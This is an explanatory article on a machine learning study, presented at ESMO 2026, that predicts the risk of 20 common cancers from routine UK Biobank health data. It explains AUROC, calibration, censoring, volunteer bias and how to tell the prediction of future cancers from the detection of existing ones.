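# Predicting the risk of common cancers from routine health data: the machine learning study reported at the 2026 ESMO Congress

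## The study and the terms needed to judge it

An international team presented about 500 machine learning models that estimate a person's risk of 20 common cancers at the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) congress in Madrid in October 2026. A risk model is a formula or program that uses facts about a person to calculate a probability or score for a future disease. In machine learning, a computer works out the formula from the records of many people, some of whom later fell ill. These models use routine data, which doctors already collect in ordinary care or at a check-up, such as standard blood tests, diagnoses, age, weight and smoking. Some versions add genetic data and metabolomic data (measurements of many small molecules in the blood).

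The first author, Paul-Henry Koop, works at the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health in Dresden, which belongs to TU Dresden's medical faculty and the university hospital (TU Dresden, 2026). Koop's team built the models on data from UK Biobank, a volunteer study that recruited about 500,000 British adults between 2006 and 2010. The fullest news account, Europa Press' *Los modelos de aprendizaje automático podrían ayudar a identificar a personas* (2026), reports that the analysis covered 463,620 participants followed for about 18 years. In that time, 57,055 of them (12.3%) developed cancer.

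The models predicted cancer better than traditional statistical methods. Their results were promising for lung, oesophageal and liver cancer, and weaker for ovarian, breast and cervical cancer. Much of their predictive power came from routine blood tests and medical history, and genetic and metabolomic data improved the predictions only slightly.

### What the models are for

In a statement quoted by Europa Press, Koop says the models could serve as low-cost prescreening tools for certain cancers, using data clinics already collect. Prescreening means using existing data to choose who should be offered a further test. The restriction to certain cancers matters because the models' performance was limited for several of the 20.

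The term "low-cost" also needs qualification. A hospital that already holds a patient's blood count and diagnoses can compute a score at almost no cost. But every patient the score flags then needs a scan, an endoscopy or at least another blood test, all of which cost money. Whether prescreening is cheap overall depends on how many people it sends for further tests and how many of them turn out to have cancer.

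Koop also thinks the models could guide interventions that lower the risk of cancer. For example, a doctor could offer a smoker with a high lung cancer score more help with quitting, without having to look for a tumour.

Europa Press also carries a response from Marco Lorenzi, a research director at the Sophia Antipolis centre of Inria, France's national computer science research institute. Lorenzi saw promise in the team's automated analysis, which could help doctors decide which patients to see first, catch cancers earlier and ease some of the pressure on the health system. Lorenzi asked for more validation studies to check whether the models are reliable, generalise to other populations and carry biases.

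Those requests are reasonable because UK Biobank's volunteers were between 40 and 69 years old when they joined, and most are of European descent. A model that learned from them may misjudge the risk for a 30-year-old, or for someone whose ancestry or medical care differs from theirs. The team did test the models on people in Scotland, Wales, the United States and Japan, so Lorenzi is asking for more of this testing. The hope of relieving the health system is harder to support. A risk score saves work if it replaces examinations or steers them towards the people most likely to benefit, but it creates work if a clinic adds it to everything it does now.

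### What a conference report leaves out

Researchers who want to present at a medical congress submit an abstract, a summary of a few hundred words. A committee chooses among the abstracts, normally without seeing the code, the full methods or the results that did not fit. Those whose abstracts are chosen give a short talk or present a poster. A journal article usually comes later, and its reviewers can question the methods and ask for new analyses before the editors accept it. Oncologists often hear of important results at a congress first, so it is normal to present a study like this one before journal publication, but outsiders have much less to check.

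They have less still when they depend on the press. Europa Press published its account on 26 October. On the same day Arturo Ceballos covered the study for the Colombian newspaper *Diario Occidente*, and an Italian health news site followed a day later. The three accounts, Europa Press', Ceballos (2026), in *Aprendizaje automático y riesgo de cáncer*, and HealthDesk's *Modelli di apprendimento automatico possono contribuire a valutare il rischio* (2026), give the same figures in almost the same order. The sentence in which Europa Press reports that the models beat traditional statistics also appears, word for word, at the head of Agencia SINC's *El aprendizaje automático ayudaría a identificar a las personas con más riesgo*. All this points to a common press release. The agreement between the accounts is therefore good evidence of what the team announced, and no evidence at all that anyone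 has checked it. (HealthDesk also labels its article "ASCO 2026", after the American oncology society, though its text correctly names ESMO.)

Neither Europa Press nor HealthDesk lists the 20 cancers or makes clear whether the 57,055 cases are cancers of those 20 types or of any type. The team trained about 500 models, an average of about 25 per cancer. Presumably it trained separate models for different combinations of data and different prediction horizons (the periods that predictions cover, for example the next 15 years), but neither outlet breaks the number down. The two outlets also don't report what kind of machine learning the team used, which traditional methods it compared the models with, or how large the advantage was.

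The news accounts also leave gaps in the results. Their only performance figure is an AUROC of 0.83 at 15 years for a composite outcome, meaning that the team treated several cancers as a single event to predict. The accounts do not name those cancers or give a margin of error. They describe the lung cancer results as promising but give no figure for lung cancer or any other single cancer. They also omit calibration, sensitivity and positive predictive value, all of which a clinic would want to know before using a model on patients.

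A journal paper by some of the same researchers shows how much more detail is normally available. *Machine learning predicts hepatocellular carcinoma risk from routine clinical data* (Clusmann, Koop, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the most common form of liver cancer. Its abstract gives the number of cases (983 among more than 900,000 people) and names the data used to develop the model (UK Biobank) and to test it (the American research programme All of Us). The two studies share authors and data, but this paper cannot reliably fill the gaps in the ESMO study. The team may have used a different method for 20 cancers, and nothing in the news accounts shows that it used the same one.

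Medical researchers also have a checklist, TRIPOD+AI, of what a study of a prediction model should report. *Three-year risk prediction of aortic stenosis using routine medical records*, a study of a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, follows it. The paper reports that the model uses 55 clinical features, was trained on records from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and was then tested on UK Biobank. Another group could try to repeat the work from that information, but the news accounts of the ESMO study don't give enough detail to do the same.

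### Risk, detection and screening

Headlines about computers that "predict cancer" tend to run together three activities that succeed and fail in different ways.

Suppose a risk model uses a healthy 50-year-old woman's current results to estimate that she has a 4% chance of developing bowel cancer over the next 15 years. Her outcome cannot show that the model is wrong, because the estimate implies that 4 of every 100 people with her score will develop the cancer and 96 will not, and she could be in either group. Only the records of a large group over many years can show that the model is wrong.

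A detection test, by contrast, is used to find out whether she has a tumour now. A doctor can often confirm or rule out a tumour within weeks, for instance by colonoscopy and biopsy. The test can therefore be clearly wrong about this one woman, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a cancer.

In a screening programme, a health service invites people who have no symptoms, tests them, follows up suspicious results and treats the cancers it finds. The programme succeeds if it prevents enough deaths and serious illness to outweigh the harm from false alarms and from treating tumours that would never have caused trouble. Even with an accurate test, a programme can be poor if early treatment makes little difference or few people attend. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) pointed out in *Predicting cancer risks on the basis of national health data* that screening programmes exist for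 only a few types of tumour, and that not everyone takes up the offer.

In prescreening, a risk score is used to decide whom to invite for a detection test, which then looks for a tumour. Those running the screening programme have to show that the whole sequence benefits people. DKFZ announced its own risk models in 2024. Its scientists, with colleagues at the European Bioinformatics Institute, used Danish health registers to estimate individual risks for 20 types of cancer. They suggested that the estimates could identify people at high risk, for whom researchers could then test tailored early detection programmes. The general idea is therefore at least two years older than the Madrid presentation. The ESMO study mainly adds the emphasis on blood tests and the range of countries in which the team tried the models.

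Predicting the risk of a future cancer is hard to separate from detecting an existing one, because a database records when a doctor diagnosed a cancer but cannot record when it began. If a participant gave blood in 2008 and was diagnosed with leukaemia in 2010, the disease may already have been altering the blood in 2008. If so, a model that gave this person a high score was in effect detecting the leukaemia. Koop's team suspects that some of its short-term predictions are detections of existing cancers.

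### Four measures of a risk model

The team reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is named after a graph. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who develops the cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Here is an invented example with seven people, three of whom go on to develop cancer.

| Person | Risk according to the model | Developed cancer |
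|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | yes |
| B | 20% | yes |
| C | 12% | no |
| D | 10% | no |
| E | 8% | yes |
| F | 5% | no |
| G | 2% | no |

Pairing each of the three people who develop cancer with each of the four who do not gives 12 pairs. A and B both score higher than all four healthy people, so the model orders those eight pairs correctly. E scores higher than F and G but lower than C and D, which adds two correct pairs and two wrong ones. The model therefore orders 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. A model that assigned scores at random would get about six right, for an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.0.

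The team's AUROC for its composite outcome at 15 years is also 0.83. This figure measures only how well the models rank people by risk. It does not mean that the models are right about 83% of people, that they find 83% of cancers, or that 83% of people with high scores fall ill. If every risk in the table were divided by ten, so that A's fell from 30% to 3%, the AUROC would not change.

Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 5% risk to a large group of people, about 5% of them will develop the cancer. The seven risks in the table add up to 87%, so a little under one case was expected, but there were three. With only seven people, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the same pattern held among 7,000 people, with 870 cases expected and 3,000 observed, the model would still rank people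 just as well but would understate their risk more than threefold. Doctors who gave patients these percentages would then badly mislead them about their chance of developing cancer.

The other two measures require a threshold, the score above which a person counts as high risk. Sensitivity is the share of future cancer cases that the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who develop the cancer. With a threshold of 15%, the model in the table flags A and B, so its sensitivity is two out of three and its positive predictive value is two out of two. With a threshold of 7%, it flags A to E. Its sensitivity rises to three out of three, but its positive predictive value falls to three out of five because two of the people it flags do not develop the cancer.

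The table makes the model look more useful than it would be in practice, because three of its seven people develop cancer. In UK Biobank about one in eight did over 18 years, and any single cancer is much rarer than that. The 983 liver cancers that Clusmann and colleagues studied amount to roughly one case for every 900 people. Even if a model could pick out a group with ten times the average risk of such a cancer, which would be a considerable feat, only about one in 90 people in that group would develop it. The AUROC does not reflect this, because it compares people who fall ill with people who do not, regardless of how many there are of each. Ceballos reports that Koop's team warns that many of the people whom the models identify as high risk would never develop the disease.

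## Choosing the people and ruling out cancers already present

UK Biobank holds records on half a million people. To train a risk model on them, researchers first set a baseline date for each participant, usually the day of their first visit to an assessment centre. The model can use anything in the records by that day, such as a blood result or an earlier diagnosis. It then predicts whether a doctor will diagnose the cancer between that day and the end of the prediction horizon.

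Suppose a man gives blood in 2009, develops jaundice in 2013 and is diagnosed with bile duct cancer two months later. If a model predicting his risk as of 2009 includes the jaundice in its inputs, an error called leakage, it will look very accurate in testing but fail in a clinic, where nobody has records from four years in the future.

Koop co-authored *Machine learning for population-level risk prediction of future cholangiocarcinoma* (van Haag, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026), which describes the procedure in detail for bile duct cancer. The ESMO study may have used a different one. The researchers searched UK Biobank's hospital, cancer registry and death records for five diagnosis codes and found 649 cases among 487,495 participants. Cancer registries confirmed 398 of them. The other 251 came from hospital or death records, which can include cases that a registry missed, but also coding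 errors and suspected cancers that later scans ruled out. The yearly rate was 8.2 cases per 100,000 people, compared with a UK average of 2.2. Much of that difference must be due to age, because UK Biobank recruited no children or young adults, but a broad definition of a case may also have contributed.

A person can also have more than one baseline. In the American All of Us data, van Haag and colleagues grouped each participant's records by year and tried to predict the next five years from each, so 167,782 people supplied 330,433 observations. This is similar to recalculating a patient's risk at every check-up.

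UK Biobank recruited 503,317 people, according to *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017). The ESMO study included 463,620, about 40,000 fewer, and the news accounts don't explain the difference. Researchers normally exclude people who had cancer before baseline, and often those with too many missing measurements.

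### People who die or leave before the horizon ends

Some participants move abroad, withdraw their consent or die of something else before the horizon ends. Statisticians call a record that breaks off early "censored". Labeling these people cancer-free is the easiest way to handle their records, but it can make the risk estimates inaccurate.

In an invented example with 1,000 people and a ten-year horizon, 50 people develop the cancer in the first five years. Then 190 of the remaining 950 emigrate. In the next five years, 10% of the 760 who stayed develop the cancer, which adds 76 cases and brings the recorded total to 126.

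| Treatment of the 190 emigrants | Calculation | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as cancer-free | 126 of 1,000 | 12.6% |
| Leave them out altogether | 126 of 810 | 15.6% |
| Count them only for the five years on record | 5% + (95% × 10%) | 14.5% |

If the emigrants face the same risk as those who stayed, 14.5% is correct, because about 19 of the emigrants will develop the cancer abroad, where the database has no record of it.

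Now suppose that the 190 died of heart attacks instead. They can no longer develop cancer, so 12.6% is the true share of the 1,000 who will be diagnosed within ten years, and 14.5% is what the share would be if nobody died of something else first. Statisticians call such deaths competing events. A patient weighing up a colonoscopy needs the 12.6%. But a model that arrives at this figure by labelling the dead as cancer-free also builds in the death rate of the people in its training data, so its cancer risks will be too low for a population where fewer people die of heart disease.

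Deaths from other causes are also concentrated among the people most likely to get cancer. Researchers at University College London tested four standard heart disease risk calculators on more than five million people, and HospiMedica's *existing cardiovascular risk calculators predict several common cancers* reports that the calculators also estimated the risk of common cancers. A heavy smoker, for example, is at high risk of both lung cancer and a heart attack. If many heavy smokers die of heart disease before a lung tumour appears, a model that counts them as cancer-free will understate the risk of lung cancer for those who survive.

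Survival models avoid part of the problem by using each record for as long as it lasts. Someone who emigrates after five years counts for those five years and then drops out. The best-known survival model, the Cox model, compares each person diagnosed with everyone still under observation at that time. *Predicting time-to-first cancer diagnosis across multiple cancer types* evaluates Cox models and two machine learning survival methods, survival trees and random survival forests, in UK Biobank. To estimate a patient's real-world risk, researchers still have to combine the output of such a model with an estimate of the patient's chance of dying before any cancer diagnosis.

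Van Haag and colleagues used a simpler method to check their results over time. They redefined the outcome for horizons between 3 and 10 years and scored the model on the full cohort each time, which implies that participants who died without the diagnosis counted as non-cases.

UK Biobank has lost far more participants to death than to withdrawal. By January 2026 only 470 of 502,411 participants had withdrawn their consent, whereas Fry and colleagues counted 13,671 deaths between the ages of 45 and 74 in roughly the first seven years. In the Japanese database JMDC, departures are the bigger problem, because it draws on company health insurers and people can drop out of it when they change jobs or retire. The news accounts don't report how Koop's team handled deaths or incomplete records in any of the databases. How they did so matters a good deal over a 15-year horizon, because a participant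 who joined at 69 would be 84 at the end.

### Who volunteered for UK Biobank

UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who were registered with the National Health Service and lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres. Only 5.45% took part. Fry and colleagues found that participation was higher in the least deprived areas (8.3%) than in the most deprived (3.1%), and higher among people aged 60 or over (9%) than among those aged 40 to 44 (3%).

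They then set the volunteers beside the Health Survey for England and, for home ownership, the 2001 census of England and Wales.

| Group | UK Biobank | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 45–54 who smoke | 15% | 22% |
| Women aged 45–54 who smoke | 11% | 20% |
| Men aged 45–54 with obesity | 25.6% | 31.5% |
| Women aged 45–54 with obesity | 23.0% | 32.2% |
| Men aged 45–54 with cardiovascular disease | 4.6% | 10.9% |
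| Women aged 45–54 with cardiovascular disease | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| People aged 50–64 who own their home outright | 56.7% | 40.6% |

*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* reports a similar result using the 2011 census. Of the people who had been eligible to join, 9.3% described their health as poor, compared with 4.4% of the volunteers, even though the volunteers were about three and a half years older on average.

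The volunteers also lived longer. Fry and colleagues found that death rates at ages 70 to 74 were 46.2% below the national figure in men and 55.5% below it in women. Cancer rates differed much less, and were 11.8% lower in men and 18.1% lower in women. Because volunteers develop somewhat less cancer, a model's risks are too low for the general population, but their lower death rates have the opposite effect, since many more of them survive other diseases long enough to be diagnosed with cancer.

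Lung cancer was markedly rarer among the volunteers than in the country as a whole, and breast cancer was about as common. Prostate cancer was more common among the volunteers at every age. A likely reason is that health-conscious men more often ask for a blood test that finds prostate tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed.

A model can correct for some of these differences if it has the right inputs. Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of everyone else develop lung cancer. In UK Biobank, 15% of men aged 45 to 54 are smokers, so their average risk is about 2.4%. In the general population, 22% of men that age are smokers, so the average is about 3.0%. A model that has smoking status as an input still gives each man the right risk in both groups.

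How well the correction works depends on how well the inputs describe people. Among male smokers of that age, 46% in UK Biobank smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day, against 41% nationally. A model that recorded smoking only as yes or no would learn from unusually heavy smokers and overstate an ordinary smoker's risk. Other differences, such as exposure to dust or fumes at work, may be missing from the inputs. Before a clinic gives a patient a percentage risk, somebody therefore has to check the model's percentages against the population the clinic serves.

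The order in which a model ranks people is less sensitive to an unrepresentative sample. Fry and colleagues argued that researchers can study how an exposure relates to a disease without a representative sample, since smoking, for example, harms the lungs of volunteers and non-volunteers alike. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* cites a comparison with 18 other cohort studies that partly supports this argument. Risk factors had effects in the same direction in UK Biobank as in the other studies, but the effects differed in size.

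*Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* describes a less reassuring analysis, in which researchers reweighted UK Biobank to resemble the population it had invited and found that nearly all the associations they examined were biased. A few changed sign. Such bias can arise when both variables under study affect who volunteers. If people tend to join because they are well educated or because they are healthy, the less educated volunteers will be unusually healthy, and education will seem to matter less for health than it does.

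Those associations were between demographic characteristics, which strongly affect whether people volunteer. A liver enzyme level that the participant doesn't know and a cancer that appears ten years later should affect volunteering much less. Ranking people by blood results is therefore probably more reliable than ranking them by education or income, though the estimated size of each effect may still be wrong.

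Researchers can reduce the bias by giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely volunteered. The weights in *Reweighting UK Biobank* lowered the average age in 2011 from 59.5 to 56.2, close to the eligible population's 55.9, and average years of education from 13.6 to 12.9, compared with 12.6 in that population. Weighting can't fix differences that the census didn't record. National registers, such as the Danish ones used for the risk models that DKFZ announced in 2024, avoid this bias because they cover residents whether or not they would join a study. The news accounts don't mention any reweighting in the ESMO study.

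### Tumours that were there from the start

Other cancers besides leukaemia can also alter the blood before a doctor finds them, so a model that appears to predict a cancer may be detecting one already present. A bowel tumour that bleeds slowly uses up the body's iron and lowers haemoglobin. A growth that narrows a bile duct raises certain liver enzymes.

Other inputs can mislead in the same way. *Predicting time-to-first cancer diagnosis* found that a lower body mass index was associated with a higher risk of lung cancer. Thinness is unlikely to be the cause. The association could arise because smokers tend to weigh less, or because an undiagnosed tumour can cause weight loss.

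Whether this is a flaw depends on the model's purpose. *Deep learning-based identification of patients at increased risk of cancer* (2024) describes a model that uses common blood markers to estimate a patient's odds of cancer over the next 12 months. Its developers want to find early traces of a tumour. In a model of 15-year risk, those traces are a problem because the model's accuracy may come largely from people who already had cancer, when it was too late for a doctor to prevent it.

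Koop's team tried to reduce the effect by excluding cancers found in the first year of follow-up. Europa Press wrote that the team excluded them from "the corresponding analysis", which doesn't make clear whether the rule applied to every result or only to some. Van Haag and colleagues also used a one-year rule, removing 83 people whose records mentioned bile duct cancer before baseline or within a year of it. They said they did this to avoid training the model on signs of cancer that was already present.

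One year is a sensible minimum, but it is too short for some cancers. A one-year exclusion would not remove the participant from the earlier example, who gave blood in 2008 and was diagnosed with leukaemia in 2010. Many prostate cancers grow unnoticed for much longer than that, and even a fast-growing tumour can go undiagnosed for more than a year if its symptoms are vague.

A longer exclusion period removes more cases, which is a particular problem for rare cancers because they have few to begin with. It also makes the test less like ordinary practice. A clinic can't exclude patients who will be diagnosed next year, because it doesn't know who they are. It will run the model on everyone, and some of the people the model flags will already have a tumour. Finding them could be valuable, provided they would otherwise have waited a long time for a diagnosis.

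Another method counts backwards from the diagnosis. In *multi agent llm cancer risk prediction*, the US health data company Truveta describes a system that uses a patient's records only up to one year before the cancer diagnosis, or before a matched date for people without cancer. This safeguard is weaker because every patient with cancer can have records from as little as 13 months before diagnosis, when a tumour may well be present. With a single blood sample at baseline, as in UK Biobank, only patients diagnosed early in the second year have a gap that short between sample and diagnosis.

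### Leukaemia, myeloma and the stages before cancer

Europa Press reports that performance fell as the prediction horizon grew longer for two blood cancers, acute myeloid leukaemia (a fast-growing cancer of the cells that form blood) and multiple myeloma (a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow). The ESMO team therefore suspects that some short-term predictions are really detections of cancers already present. Neither Europa Press nor HealthDesk reports how far performance fell or at what point.

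The explanation is plausible because both diseases arise in the tissue that makes blood cells, so they can directly affect a standard blood count. But it fits acute myeloid leukaemia less well, because that disease usually goes from the first clear abnormality to diagnosis within weeks or months. If the team did exclude the first year from these results, that should have removed most of the patients who had fully developed leukaemia at baseline.

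These exclusions may still leave people with an earlier stage that is neither an ordinary risk factor nor a cancer. Nearly all myelomas develop from a condition called monoclonal gammopathy of undetermined significance, or MGUS, in which a group of identical cells in the bone marrow produces too much of a single antibody. About 3% of people over 50 have MGUS. Most never notice it, but each year roughly 1% of people with MGUS develop myeloma or a related disease. The extra antibody can raise the total protein measured in a standard blood test. Some acute leukaemias likewise follow years in which blood-forming cells carry mutations or produce too few healthy cells.

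A model that detects MGUS has found an existing condition, possibly ten years before any cancer. A doctor can confirm it with a further blood test and monitor the patient. This is more useful than a vague warning of higher risk and less alarming than the discovery of a tumour, although most people told they have MGUS will never develop myeloma.

The same question applies to two of the cancers with promising results. Liver cancer often follows cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, and one type of oesophageal cancer can follow Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. A model that mainly recognises patients already known to have these conditions gives doctors little new information. Van Haag and colleagues checked for this problem in bile duct cancer. They removed participants diagnosed with cirrhosis or inflamed bile ducts, for whom guidelines would already recommend monitoring,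 and retrained the models. The remaining group still contained 87% of the cases, and the best AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.70.

### Separating prediction from detection

Blood tests still added information about cancers diagnosed more than five years later, which is the strongest evidence that the ESMO models do more than detect existing tumours. Five years is long enough to rule out most fast-growing tumours, but not slow ones or conditions such as MGUS. The news accounts don't give the size of the contribution or name the cancers for which it held, so the result could reflect a strong effect in liver cancer and none in the other 19.

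A full paper should report results for each cancer by horizon, and preferably for separate periods. A ten-year result normally includes cancers from the first few years, which can hide poor performance in later years. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.90 for 100 cancers in years one to five and 0.60 for another 100 in years six to ten. If the comparison group is the same throughout, the AUROC for the whole decade is 0.75, even though the model did little better than chance in the second half. Van Haag's team also saw performance decline over longer horizons, all of which began at baseline.

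Repeating the analysis without the cancers diagnosed in the first two, three and five years would help to show whether undiagnosed tumours affect the results. If performance drops sharply when the second year's cancers are excluded and then holds steady, undiagnosed tumours probably explain the drop. A slow decline would fit a precursor condition better, since some people have it at baseline and others develop it later. Predictions based on smoking or inherited risk should weaken least as the exclusion period lengthens.

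The stage at diagnosis, meaning how far a tumour has grown or spread, can also help show whether a cancer was already present when a person gave blood. If most of the people a model flags are diagnosed with advanced cancer within two or three years, many of their tumours were probably already there. Early-stage cancers diagnosed after eight or ten years would be much better evidence that the model can predict future cancers. This check works for lung or bowel cancer but not for acute myeloid leukaemia, which doctors don't stage by size and spread because it is in the blood and bone marrow from the start.

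## Choosing which data to feed the models

After setting a baseline date for each participant, researchers choose which facts known by that date to give the model. This choice affects both the model's accuracy and who can use it. Almost any doctor can look up a patient's age and latest blood count, but very few could obtain measurements of 143 small molecules in the blood.

### What each kind of data can reveal

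Doctors already know a patient's age and sex, and age is the strongest single predictor of most cancers because cells accumulate damage over decades. A model given only the ages of UK Biobank's volunteers would rank their cancer risk much better than chance. A more complicated model is therefore worth having only if it predicts cancer clearly better than age and sex alone. The news accounts of the ESMO study don't give that comparison.

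Lifestyle data come from a questionnaire that takes a few minutes. Tobacco smoke damages DNA in the airways, and the risk of lung cancer depends on how much and how long a person has smoked. Researchers often combine the two as pack-years, so a pack a day for 20 years and two packs a day for 10 years both count as 20. Drinking is harder to measure because many people understate it.

HDR UK's *Existing cardiovascular disease risk prediction tools could aid cancer prevention* describes the University College London study of heart disease calculators. The calculators estimated the risk of prostate, bowel and breast cancer over ten years about as well as a specialist cancer calculator did. They rely largely on age, smoking, weight, blood pressure, cholesterol and existing illnesses, which are cheap to record.

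Diagnoses are already in a patient's records. Some name a disease that can lead to cancer, such as cirrhosis for liver cancer or ulcerative colitis for bowel cancer. Others share a cause with cancer. Chronic lung disease in a smoker, for example, shows that smoke has already done harm. EMBL (the European Molecular Biology Laboratory) and DKFZ used national health registers to develop the Danish models for 20 cancers.

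Standard blood tests show how well organs are working. Damaged liver cells release enzymes into the blood, so high levels of ALT and AST suggest liver injury. Levels of another enzyme, gamma-GT, also rise with heavy drinking and blocked bile ducts. The number of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, tends to fall as the liver scars, because blood backs up into the spleen, which enlarges and traps them. Together, these tests can reveal undiagnosed liver disease, although none of them is designed to detect cancer.

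Genetic data come in two main forms. A few rare variants, such as harmful changes in the BRCA1 gene, greatly raise a carrier's risk. Thousands of common variants each have a tiny effect, and researchers add up these effects in a polygenic score. A person needs only one genetic test in a lifetime, but most patients have never had one.

Metabolomics measures fats, amino acids and other molecules, and could pick up changes in metabolism that standard tests miss. But it repeats some of what those tests measure, and clinics seldom offer it.

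### Adding the data in layers

To find out what each kind of data contributes, researchers train a model on the cheapest data and test it on people who were not in the training data. They then train it again with the next kind of data included. If they test both versions on the same people, the rise in AUROC is the gain from the new data. They have to retrain because the new data change how much the old inputs matter. For example, once a model includes gamma-GT, a patient's own account of their drinking may add much less to the prediction.

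Because of this overlap, the gain from each kind of data depends on the order in which researchers add it. Whatever they add last can contribute only what the earlier layers missed. Researchers can instead start with the full model and leave out one kind of data at a time. *Contribution of Risk Factors, Including Polygenic Score, to the Multifactorial Risk Assessment*, a Canadian breast cancer study, does this with family history, breast density, questionnaire answers and a polygenic score, and compares how each reduced model sorts women into risk groups. But leaving out one input can also make it look unimportant if another carries the same information.

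The ESMO team found that genetic and metabolomic data added only a little to blood tests and medical history. This finding is hard to interpret because the news accounts don't report the size of the gain, either overall or for each cancer, or the order in which the team added the data. The AUROC of 0.83 doesn't help, because it is for a composite outcome that, according to Europa Press, included the cancers whose risk could be estimated from routine clinical data. That outcome may exclude the cancers for which genetic data would have helped most.

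### The liver cancer study

Koop and Jan Clusmann had already built PRE-Screen-HCC, a set of models that predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer. Their paper, *Machine learning predicts hepatocellular carcinoma risk from routine clinical data*, appeared online in *Cancer Discovery* in March 2026. Clusmann, Koop and colleagues' November 2024 preprint, *Machine learning predicts liver cancer risk from routine clinical data*, describes the methods at length. The figures below come from the preprint unless another source is named.

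The "more than 900,000 people" in the abstract are the members of two cohorts, about 502,000 in UK Biobank and 409,000 in All of Us, but the tests used far fewer. The researchers trained the models on data from UK Biobank's English centres, except Newcastle. They kept Newcastle and the Scottish and Welsh centres for testing, which gave them a test group of 93,623 people. In All of Us, they could use only the 126,896 participants who had at least one blood result and basic personal details.

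UK Biobank supplied 538 of the 983 cancers, and All of Us the other 445. On average, the cancer diagnosis came 8.7 years after the first visit. *A Machine Learning Model May Enable Liver Cancer Risk Prediction*, a press release from the journal's publisher, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), reports that 69% of the UK Biobank cases had no earlier diagnosis of cirrhosis, viral hepatitis or another chronic liver disease. This matters because doctors mainly offer liver cancer screening to people with known cirrhosis. In the preprint, 41% of all the patients received a liver disease diagnosis only in the two years after their cancer diagnosis, and 28% never received one.

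The team trained random forests, which combine the results of many simple decision trees, on each kind of data separately. They tested the models on everyone in the held-back group and on an at-risk subgroup with known liver disease or raised liver enzymes.

| Data used alone | AUROC, everyone | AUROC, at-risk subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Demographics and lifestyle | 0.80 | 0.78 |
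| Metabolomics | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Diagnoses | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Genetic variants | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The team then added the data in layers, starting with demographics and lifestyle. Adding diagnoses and blood tests brought the AUROC to 0.88. Genetic variants did not raise it further. Metabolomics raised it a little for the whole group, but the researchers could not check this in All of Us.

The order in which data types are added affects how much each one appears to contribute. Adding diagnoses and blood tests to demographics raises the AUROC by 0.08, from 0.80 to 0.88, but adding everything else to blood tests raises it by only 0.02. Metabolomics alone predicts nearly as well as demographics and lifestyle, but it adds almost nothing when included last, presumably because it reflects the same liver and metabolic problems as the standard tests.

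Much of the risk can be predicted without machine learning. The at-risk subgroup, people with a known liver disease or raised enzymes, made up 22% of the test group but had 72 of its 90 cancers. Classifying people only by whether they were in this subgroup would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.79, the same as aMAP, the best of the published scores the researchers tried, which uses age, sex, albumin, bilirubin and platelets. The random forest did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.88.

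The comparison with published scores somewhat overstates the new model's advantage, because none of those scores was made for ranking the general population. FIB-4, APRI and NFS are used to judge whether a liver is scarred, and aMAP predicts cancer in people who already have chronic liver disease. When Clusmann and colleagues trained a random forest on only the inputs of aMAP, it beat the original score but did worse than their models with more data. So the advantage came partly from fitting a new model and partly from the extra data. They could not compare their work with earlier machine learning models for liver cancer because nobody had published those models in usable form.

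A clinic would not need hundreds of inputs. Clinicians on the team picked 75 routine ones, and the researchers then dropped the least useful. Cutting the inputs from 75 to 30 significantly reduced performance, but cutting them further to 15 did not. According to AACR, the version with 15 inputs still outperformed the existing scores.

The preprint's use of diagnoses is questionable because it includes codes recorded up to five years after the first visit, a limit the researchers set to keep later diagnoses out. If doctors found a man's liver cancer in year four and discovered his cirrhosis during the same investigation, the model could use the cirrhosis to "predict" the cancer. This leakage, described earlier, may have inflated the results for diagnoses. It can't explain the 0.86 for blood tests alone, because UK Biobank took the blood at the first visit.

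The result may also not hold where liver cancer has other causes. AACR lists the low share of patients with viral hepatitis among the study's limitations. *Risk Scores for Stratifying Hepatocellular Carcinoma and Optimizing Surveillance Strategies* describes PLAN-B, a model for people with chronic hepatitis B. Its inputs include the amount of viral DNA in the blood and the antiviral drug a patient takes. In a Korean test group, PLAN-B scored 0.79 on the C-index, a measure similar to the AUROC for data on time to diagnosis, compared with 0.64 to 0.74 for earlier scores. Viral DNA is an obvious thing to measure in these patients, though few people in UK Biobank would need the test.

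### Where genetic data could help more

The only genetic data the liver study tested were common variants that earlier research had linked to liver disease, such as one in the gene PNPLA3. In *A polygenetic risk score combined with environmental factors better predict susceptibility to hepatocellular carcinoma*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of scoring variants in a Chinese population and found that a polygenic score predicted the cancer better than a weighted genetic risk score. They recommend combining the polygenic score with drinking history, hepatitis B infection, cirrhosis and family history. Those factors don't include liver enzymes or platelets, so the result doesn't show that the polygenic score would improve a model that already uses them.

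Genetic data may well be more useful for predicting risk in younger people. The PNPLA3 variant makes the liver store more fat, which can injure it over many years. By the time a carrier is 60, the injury may show in liver enzyme levels, and a model that has those levels gains little from genetic data. At 25, the levels may still be normal, but a genetic test can already detect the variant. UK Biobank recruited middle-aged and older people, so it can't show how useful genetic data would be that early in life.

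The AUROC can also fail to reflect a large benefit to a few people. In an invented example, 300 of 100,000 women carry a variant that gives them a 60% lifetime risk of breast cancer, and the other 99,700 have a 12% risk. Of these women, 180 carriers and 11,964 non-carriers develop the disease. A model that used only this variant would have an AUROC of 0.507, barely better than chance, although the result would matter a great deal to the 300 carriers.

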